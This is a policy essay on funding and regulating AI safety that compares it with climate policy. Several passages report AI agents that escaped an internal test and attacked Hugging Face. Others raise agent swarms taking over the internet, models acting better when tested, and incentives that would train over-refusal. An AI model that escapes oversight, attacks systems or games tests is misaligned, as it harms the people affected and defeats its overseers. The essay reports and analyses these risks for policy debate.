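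David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in the industry's interest. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford testing and paperwork more easily than small rivals can. But SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, so it does little to keep start-ups out. A rule that applied to every developer would do more to protect the leading companies.

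Amodei's support can also be both sincere and self-interested. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it loses less if a law slows them all. Fossil fuel companies had little reason to want a carbon price, even one that applied to all of them, because it would have shrunk their whole market. A short delay might leave AI companies with the same customers as before, which could make some of them easier to win over than coal companies were. But an executive who calls for a slowdown in general may still fight a particular bill.

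The new Congress will take office in January 2027 with Trump still president. Even if every Democratic senator supports a safety bill, it will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. Budget reconciliation, which Democrats used to pass the Inflation Reduction Act with 50 senators, is poorly suited to rules on testing because they barely affect the budget. Incoming committee chairs have promised many investigations of AI companies, but Lau and colleagues report that some of the chairs are lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

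States could well act first, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. Each new state law would give companies another reason to ask Congress to preempt state laws, and Democrats would then have to decide how strict a federal law must be before they agree to preemption.

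## What would an AI version of clean-energy industrial policy pay for?

An AI version of clean-energy industrial policy would pay companies, universities and public bodies to make AI safer, and supporters could present it as a plan for jobs, growth and security. Britain has started something like this. In October 2026 the government announced about £600 million of funding, mostly to defend against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) combined this with money for chip design and training, and promised skilled jobs and benefits "in every postcode".

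Public money could do the most good by funding safety work that customers won't pay for, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or stopping foreign spies from stealing them. Companies already have a reason to do safety work that makes a product sell better, so funding that work would do less good.

### What governments pay for now

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release and researches ways to make them safer, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The October package gives it another £120 million.

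Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), without increasing its funding.

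In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money separately. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that science budgets for fiscal 2027 were still unsettled, with temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

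Governments spend far more on promoting AI than on AI safety. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is £400 million a year, six times the AI Security Institute's regular budget. The United States has pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), enough to fund CAISSI for 500 years.

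Company spending is larger still. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend at least $91 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget about every hour.

### Seven things a government could buy

| What the government buys | Who gets the money | Co-benefit | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
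| Alignment and interpretability research | Universities, nonprofits, companies | More reliable AI products | Whether new methods find faults that researchers have hidden in a model |
| Public testing | A government institute | Early warning for cyber and health agencies | Dangerous abilities that it finds before release and developers then fix |
| Independent audits | Audit firms and nonprofits | Skilled jobs, more confident customers | Share of deliberately hidden faults that auditors find |
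| Security for model weights and data centres | AI, cloud and security companies | Keeping technology from criminals and rival states | How long hired attackers need to steal a dummy model |
| Chips that help verify agreements | Chip designers and makers | Domestic chip industry, less smuggling | Whether experts can make a chip give a false report |
| Safer software for critical infrastructure | Software firms and utilities | Fewer cyberattacks and power cuts | Amount of critical code with a mathematical proof |
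| Computing time for academic safety work | Universities | Training for students | Findings that other researchers reproduce and use |

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, while interpretability research examines a model's inner workings to explain its behaviour. Britain funds both through the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute leads. The project launched in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). By its own account, it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

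The project's supporters made both catastrophe and co-benefit arguments. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control" (Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025)). At the same launch, the UK government said that solving alignment would keep Britain competitive and remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust.

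Independent auditors would check a developer's safety work much as accountants check a company's books. California's SB 53 would have guaranteed auditors customers by requiring audits, but legislators removed that requirement. A government could create some demand by buying AI only from companies that pass an audit.

Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. AI companies already want to protect their weights because they are valuable. But if terrorists misuse a stolen model, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so the company may spend too little on keeping out the most skilled attackers.

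Chips that help verify international agreements have even fewer natural buyers, because hardly anyone will pay extra for them before an agreement exists. If countries agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want proof that the others were complying. Chips could keep hard-to-fake records of how much computing they had done, so inspectors wouldn't need to see a company's code or data. The new British money for chip design in Edinburgh is meant to create jobs and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The government could require some of the designs to include verification features, much as the Inflation Reduction Act gave larger credits to projects that paid good wages.

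The main British programme on safer software is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million project of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes tools that let AI agents write software together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Such a proof covers every case, whereas ordinary tests check only some. ARIA's first demonstration may be a firewall for systems such as power grids, water supplies and air traffic control. But software with a valid proof can still be unsafe if the engineers leave a danger out of the specification.

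The programme also offers an unusually specific co-benefit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* estimates that safe use of AI in areas such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. That would quickly repay the programme's £59 million, but the estimate comes from the programme's own funder.

Academic researchers can't afford the computing time to train or study very large models. The House committee that approved the CAISSI bill also voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot programme shares computing power and data with researchers and students. Obernolte argued that without it, only large companies might do advanced AI research. But a student could use the same computers to make models more powerful, so a safety programme would have to reserve time for safety projects.

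### Choosing how to pay

Grants suit early research because a funder can judge a proposal without knowing what the results will be. The Alignment Project gives up to £1 million per project and adds £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. It also offers venture capital, which suits companies with something to sell but not most basic research.

Prizes work better when success is easy to recognise but nobody knows who will achieve it. A government might offer $5 million to the first team that finds the hidden faults in 20 test models. It would pay nothing to teams that failed, but small teams might not be able to afford to compete.

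For the verification chips, a government could use an advance purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Donor governments and the Gates Foundation used one from 2009 to get a pneumococcal vaccine to poor countries. If a government promised to buy 100,000 chips and pay $500 extra per chip for the verification feature, it would spend $50 million on that feature, and only if someone made chips that worked.

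Procurement rules, such as requiring audits or strong security, need little new money, but they raise the price of what the government buys and work only on companies that want its business. Testing institutes need a regular budget because they have to keep their experts between model releases.

Tax credits were the main tool of the Inflation Reduction Act, but they suit AI safety badly. A tax inspector can check that a solar farm exists and how much electricity it sold, but safety spending is much harder to recognise. An ordinary credit is also worth nothing to universities that pay no income tax or to companies making a loss.

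### A tax credit for audited safety spending

Suppose a government offers AI companies a 30% tax credit for audited safety spending. One developer already spends $100 million a year on safety research and spends another $20 million because of the credit. It also relabels as safety $200 million of its ordinary product work, such as getting its chatbot to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. The auditor confirms that the company spent the money and that the work made the model more reliable.

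| What the company claims for | Spending | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| New safety research | $20 million | $6 million |
| Safety research it would have done anyway | $100 million | $30 million |
| Relabelled product work | $200 million | $60 million |
| Total | $320 million | $96 million |

The government has paid $96 million for $20 million of extra research, or $4.80 per extra dollar. Without the relabelling, it would have paid $36 million, or $1.80 per extra dollar. The company can spend the other $90 million on training a more powerful model.

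The government could try to fix this by paying only for spending above the previous year's level. The company would then get nothing for its existing research, but its relabelled product work would look like new spending, so it would still collect $66 million. To stop that, auditors would also have to apply the new definition of safety to the previous year. The product work would then appear in both years and cancel out, leaving a credit of $6 million.

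Even this version assumes that safety spending would otherwise have stayed the same. If that spending would have grown by $40 million anyway, the company would claim for $60 million of growth and receive $18 million, three times as much for the same extra research. AI companies are growing so fast that this would probably happen often.

A credit limited to payments to approved outsiders, such as fees for an audit or an attempted break-in, might work better, because an invoice from another company is harder to relabel than an employee's time. But developers might choose lenient auditors, and the government still wouldn't know whether the spending had made anyone safer.

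Grants can waste money in the same way, but officials can stop them sooner. ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on a team that would develop AI able to use its verification tools, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA cancelled the plan in November 2025. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon "by default". ARIA could change its plans after a few conversations because its staff chose whom to fund. Under a tax credit, any company that met the legal definition could keep claiming until legislators changed the law.

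### Safety work improves AI instead of displacing it

A new wind farm mostly replaces electricity that a coal or gas plant would have sold. A safer AI model doesn't usually replace a dangerous one in this way. More often it's the same product with fewer faults, and people may use it more as a result.

One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-known technique in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it later helped make ChatGPT a useful product.

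British officials treat this effect as an advantage. The government hopes alignment research will speed up adoption, and it gave a similar reason for a £5 million AI security research fund (UK government). ARIA plans to release its verification tools openly, partly so that AI companies can use them to train models that reason better. Dalrymple called this a "win-win", because better models would make the tools more valuable.

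Suppose safety work makes a serious failure 40% less likely each time someone uses a model, but the improvement also doubles use. The number of failures changes by a factor of

0.6 × 2 = 1.2,

so it rises by 20%. This may still be worthwhile, since people also get twice as much use out of AI, but it isn't what a safety programme promised. Drivers can offset part of the gain from an efficient car by driving further, but seldom all of it. For AI, use is growing so quickly that it's hard to say how much of the growth comes from safety work.

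Loss of control may not depend much on how many people use a model, since a single very capable system could cause it. For that risk, we should worry more about whether safety research helps companies build more powerful systems sooner.

Some safety spending does displace something harmful. A firewall with a mathematical proof of its security can replace one that attackers know how to break, and a company with strong security may win customers from a careless rival. Public testing and security against theft do less than alignment research to make AI more useful, so they are safer to subsidise, but supporters can promise less growth from them. Companies would often pay for the work with the most attractive commercial co-benefits without a subsidy.

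Climate policy also has a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a cement works. Economists could therefore compare the cost of American tax credits with that of an emissions cap. In AI safety, nobody knows how many hidden faults an auditor would have to find to do as much good as preventing one theft of model weights. A government can compare two audit firms by giving them the same faulty model, but it can't use the result to divide its budget between audits and chips.

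Even the narrow measures can mislead. If a government pays developers for each dangerous request that a model refuses, they may train it to refuse harmless ones too. A model might also behave better in a test than in normal use. The tests in the table that use hired attackers and hidden faults are harder to game, especially if the testers keep changing them.

### Who would defend the spending, and who would control it

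Spending on AI safety could create a constituency for stricter rules later, just as supporters of clean-energy subsidies hoped that new solar companies would defend climate policy. Auditing companies, for example, would gain customers from a law that required audits, so they would have a reason to lobby for it.

A constituency for this kind of spending is beginning to form. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked Congress to increase federal funding for AI testing and standards, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The signatories included AI safety groups, two large universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. The letter was mostly about innovation and American competitiveness, which helped such different groups agree on a budget request. Signing it doesn't commit any of them to supporting a law that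 could block the release of a model.

Auditors may also want frequent audits more than strict ones. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that often gives its clients failing results will lose business. A public body could avoid this by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees.

The more serious objection is that safety bodies could come to depend on the growth of the industry they check. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised Britain's new AI biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the £165 million the government is putting into the whole biosecurity initiative. These contributions pay for useful research that the companies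 may well want done. But a lab that relies on free access to two companies' models would find it awkward to recommend restricting those models.

A levy on AI developers would make the payments compulsory, so no company could threaten to withdraw them. But the funding would still depend on the industry's growth. If a testing institute received 0.1% of what companies spend on training models, a slowdown that halved that spending would also halve the institute's budget. Public money fixed several years ahead would protect the budget better.

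Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear the administration could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money. Britain has also moved its institute closer to the head of government, into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Computer Weekly).

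A legislature could protect a testing body by requiring it to publish its results and giving its director a fixed term. Both measures would cost very little, but a campaign about jobs and growth gives legislators no particular reason to include them.

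## Does the climate comparison hold for AI, and what is lost if the catastrophe argument is dropped?

The climate comparison holds for AI only in part. In both fields, a few companies with a lot to lose can organise against a law that most people support. But climate laws can raise the price of petrol, which rules for AI developers don't do. Also, a climate law that Congress passes to create jobs still cuts emissions, whereas an AI law passed to protect jobs might do nothing about catastrophic risk. Dropping the catastrophe argument may therefore change what the law does as well as how advocates argue for it.

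### Who pays for AI rules

Carbon taxes in France and Washington State charged, or would have charged, almost every household. Rules for frontier AI fall first on a few developers. If safety testing cost a company $200 million a year and it passed the whole amount on to 100 million paying customers, each would pay $2 more a year. The tax increase planned for 2019 would have cost a typical French diesel driver about €59. The French protests are therefore a poor guide to how people would react to testing rules, and the fights in Congress are a better one.

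The public would lose more from a slowdown or a ban, though not through a direct charge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people would die because of a long delay. Most voters won't notice a cure that arrives late, which probably makes a slowdown easier to pass than a fuel tax, though opponents could feature patients in their advertisements.

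### Companies that warn about their own product

Fossil fuel companies spread doubt about climate science, while some AI developers warn about what they are building. Amodei, for example, worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Warnings from scientists and AI executives give advocates authority they lack themselves. Leticia García Martínez briefs politicians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she advises against simply announcing that AI could cause extinction. She shows politicians a 2023 statement that called reducing this risk a global priority, then lets them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it.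 Some reply that the executives are just trying to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern and responds by citing people who had less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak out.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His main objection is to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection supports having legislators write the rules independently of Anthropic, so it doesn't weaken the case for having rules. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the extinction story something the industry has imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spent two decades trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously and now wants to shut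 much of it down.

The warnings haven't persuaded Washington so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Amodei's latest proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Less time to build support

Climate damage builds up over decades, so a government can subsidise clean industries first and charge for carbon later. Countries that did this needed between 5 and 18 years on average. If Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months is roughly right, a government that funded safety companies and waited for them to lobby for stricter rules would act years too late.

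Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change much more slowly. They are also less sure that AI will soon take over AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, though agents can speed up research without doing all of it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have more time to deal with job losses. Slow change in organisations is less reassuring about loss of control, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need organisations to change how they work.

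The evidence about the worst outcomes is also weaker for AI than for climate change. Weitzman could at least draw on published studies of warming. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 20% have no past cases to work from, so their figures are only measures of their own confidence.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers that people who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed probabilities. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management said it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of disaster, while NASA engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price's rule is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is close to Weitzman's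 insurance argument and doesn't require a precise figure. The rule could forbid almost anything if someone imagines a big enough disaster, so Price relies on expert judgment to rule out the silly cases. Many leading AI scientists take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously.

### The case for arguing from something else

Many people who argue from present harms do so because they think extinction is unlikely. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and says constant attention to them has made AI's real harms worse. Experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings distract the public, but Marcus would have good reason to talk about present harms even if the warnings distracted nobody.

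Advocates who do fear extinction have tactical reasons to join him. Voters can already see chatbots that harm teenagers, so a legislator doesn't first have to win an argument about the future. A law on those harms would also provide the government with inspectors and some practice regulating AI companies, which could be useful later.

Kapoor and colleagues make a different case, for resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that governments should prepare for misuse and treat making models safe as only one of several defences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, apply the idea to American critical infrastructure, where they say the use of AI is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

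Resilience is probably the closest thing in AI policy to a climate co-benefit, because the same spending helps against both ordinary and catastrophic dangers. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system that has escaped control.

AI companies like resilience too. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. The money could do a lot of good, but developers also have an obvious reason to prefer resilience to regulation, because they can release their next models on schedule while others make the changes, such as the water company that has to buy manual pumps.

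People who fear superintelligence would say that manual pumps are no help against a system that can outthink everyone who runs them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. The two sides disagree about what AI will become, and a better choice of message can't resolve that.

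### The case for saying "extinction"

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, says in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Weitzman's argument, by contrast, is about a small chance of disaster. Soares's estimate affects which laws he can accept. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may be fairly content with safety tests that halve it, but halving an 80% risk still leaves 40%. Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, in his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

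Soares also thinks plain speaking works better. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and when a remedy doesn't match the reason given for it. If a bill's supporters say everyone might die but ask for annual reports, listeners may doubt that they mean it.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to name the extinction threat and ask for tougher rules. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what the bill was for. He quotes Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who discussed regulation in terms of competing with China and protecting new companies. He admits that he and his friend each read the evidence to fit what they already believed.

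Later events support the friend's view. Three months after the essay appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, which was indeed weaker than SB 1047. Soares could reply that SB 53 does too little to count as a success. But "annual reports" is an unfair summary of SB 1047, because the version that reached Newsom still required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

ControlAI has better evidence that politicians will listen. García Martínez and her colleagues briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and about one in three publicly supported a statement acknowledging the extinction risk. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* puts the number of supporters at more than 110.

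This shows that legislators will talk about extinction, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would vote for a halt. The statement García Martínez describes was a fairly mild request for "targeted regulation" of the most advanced systems, and signing a statement is a smaller commitment than voting for a law. Those who agreed to a meeting may also have been more open-minded than their colleagues. Nobody briefed a comparable group about jobs or children, so we don't know which argument would have won more support.

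Extinction warnings may also cross party lines more easily than climate warnings do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name came out, lists both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon among the people who praised the book. A book about climate change would struggle to win praise from both, though celebrity praise doesn't show how legislators would vote.

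ControlAI's other argument is about what happens after a law passes. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* claims that countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or stay vigilant when circumstances change, unless they understand the danger. The Inflation Reduction Act gives this some support, because local factories didn't stop Republicans from ending many of its tax credits. But Canada dropped its fuel charge even though it had justified it on climate grounds.

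### What each law would leave out

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a frontier AI law, and Yudkowsky wants a halt. We can use these six measures to test the claim that softer arguments produce laws that miss the danger. The table shows three hypothetical laws, each with only the measures that its own argument calls for.

| Measure | Jobs law | Child-safety law | National-security law |
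|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Of likely layoffs | Of harm to young users | Of help with weapons and hacking |
| Testing and audits | None | Of chatbots that children use | Of the most capable models |
| Evaluators inside companies | None | None | Possibly, if they work for the government |
| Limits on AI that builds better AI | None | None | Unlikely, since rivals might not stop |
| Slower development at the frontier | None, only slower use at work | None, only later release to children | For rivals, through export controls |
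| Worldwide halt | None | None | Unlikely without proof that rivals comply |
| Main additions | Retraining, reports of layoffs | Age checks, plans for suicidal users | Protection of models from theft |

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates these gaps. Neither the jobs law nor the child-safety law would have applied, because both deal with products that people use, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test inside the company. The agents also didn't replace any workers. The security law would have come closer to applying, since the agents carried out a cyberattack, but a law about terrorists and foreign hackers might not cover an attack that no human ordered.

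The claim is right about jobs and children and about half right about security. Climate advocates had an easier choice because a solar farm replaces the same coal whether a senator voted for it because of floods or factory jobs. But in AI, the reason for a law largely determines which systems it covers and what inspectors look for.

Advocates could try to add broader tests to a child-safety bill, such as requiring an independent laboratory to check every large model for biological risks. But parents' groups would have little reason to defend that clause if the companies objected.

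The catastrophe argument doesn't guarantee a better law, though. Legislators justified SB 53 by citing catastrophic risk, then narrowed its reporting rules so much that they might not have covered the break-in either. The argument can get a measure into the first draft, but advocates still need enough power to keep it there.

### Security and the race with China

A security argument can make a country less willing to slow down even if everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose China is racing to build powerful AI, and an American official counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If the United States races too, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, for an expected loss of 10. If it slows down, the chance falls to 6%, but the country falls behind, which the official counts as a loss of 3. The total is

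0.06 × 100 + 3 = 9,

so slowing down is slightly better. Now suppose a campaign about Chinese power convinces the official that falling behind is a loss of 10. Slowing down then costs 16, and racing looks better, although AI is no more or less dangerous than before. An extinction warning could reverse this again. If it persuades the official to count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, racing costs 100 and slowing down costs 70.

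These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is familiar in Washington. According to MIRI, when an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, he wondered whether China would pause too. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The halt Yudkowsky proposes would depend on China believing that the United States wasn't seeking an advantage. American officials who justify AI policy by the need to beat China make that harder to believe. Chinese officials also make security arguments. Gunitsky reports that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

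Still, people who make security arguments can also support international cooperation. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though he also wants to keep export controls. ControlAI tells members of Congress that superintelligence threatens national security, and asks for a global ban. It argues that superintelligence is a threat whichever country builds it, so an American lead doesn't solve the problem.

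Critics say that extinction warnings also encourage a race to build AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries and companies want to build it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that the warnings had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. This is a good answer about investors but a less convincing one about governments, which may want a dangerous technology before their rivals get it.

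### Giving reasons that aren't your own

An advocate who cares about both preventing extinction and protecting children can honestly make only the child-safety argument. Most laws pass because people with different reasons vote for the same text, and nobody has to state all their reasons. But an advocate is dishonest if they support a child-safety bill only because it would slow AI down, and tell legislators otherwise.

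Bargaining tends to expose a group whose stated reason for a bill isn't its main one. Suppose a group worried mainly about catastrophe promotes a bill on pre-release testing as a way to protect children, and the companies offer strict age checks if the group drops the tests for biological weapons. Someone who was mainly worried about children might accept. The group has to refuse, and legislators will then wonder what else it hasn't told them.

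Legislators also need to know what a rule is for. The essay *AI Risks* (2023) criticises the factions in the AI debate for speaking in coded language, and warns that lawmakers who miss the subtext may miss the real consequences of a regulation. For example, a committee that thinks a testing rule is meant to protect teenagers who use chatbots could exempt models that a company uses only internally, without realising that the rule's supporters cared most about covering those models.

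People who warn of extinction can also mislead, for example by presenting a guess of 20% as a measurement. The signatures on the 2023 statement show that the signatories consider the risk a global priority, but not that they agree on what to do about it. Amodei signed the statement but opposes a pause, so an advocate who uses his name to argue for a halt should mention his opposition.
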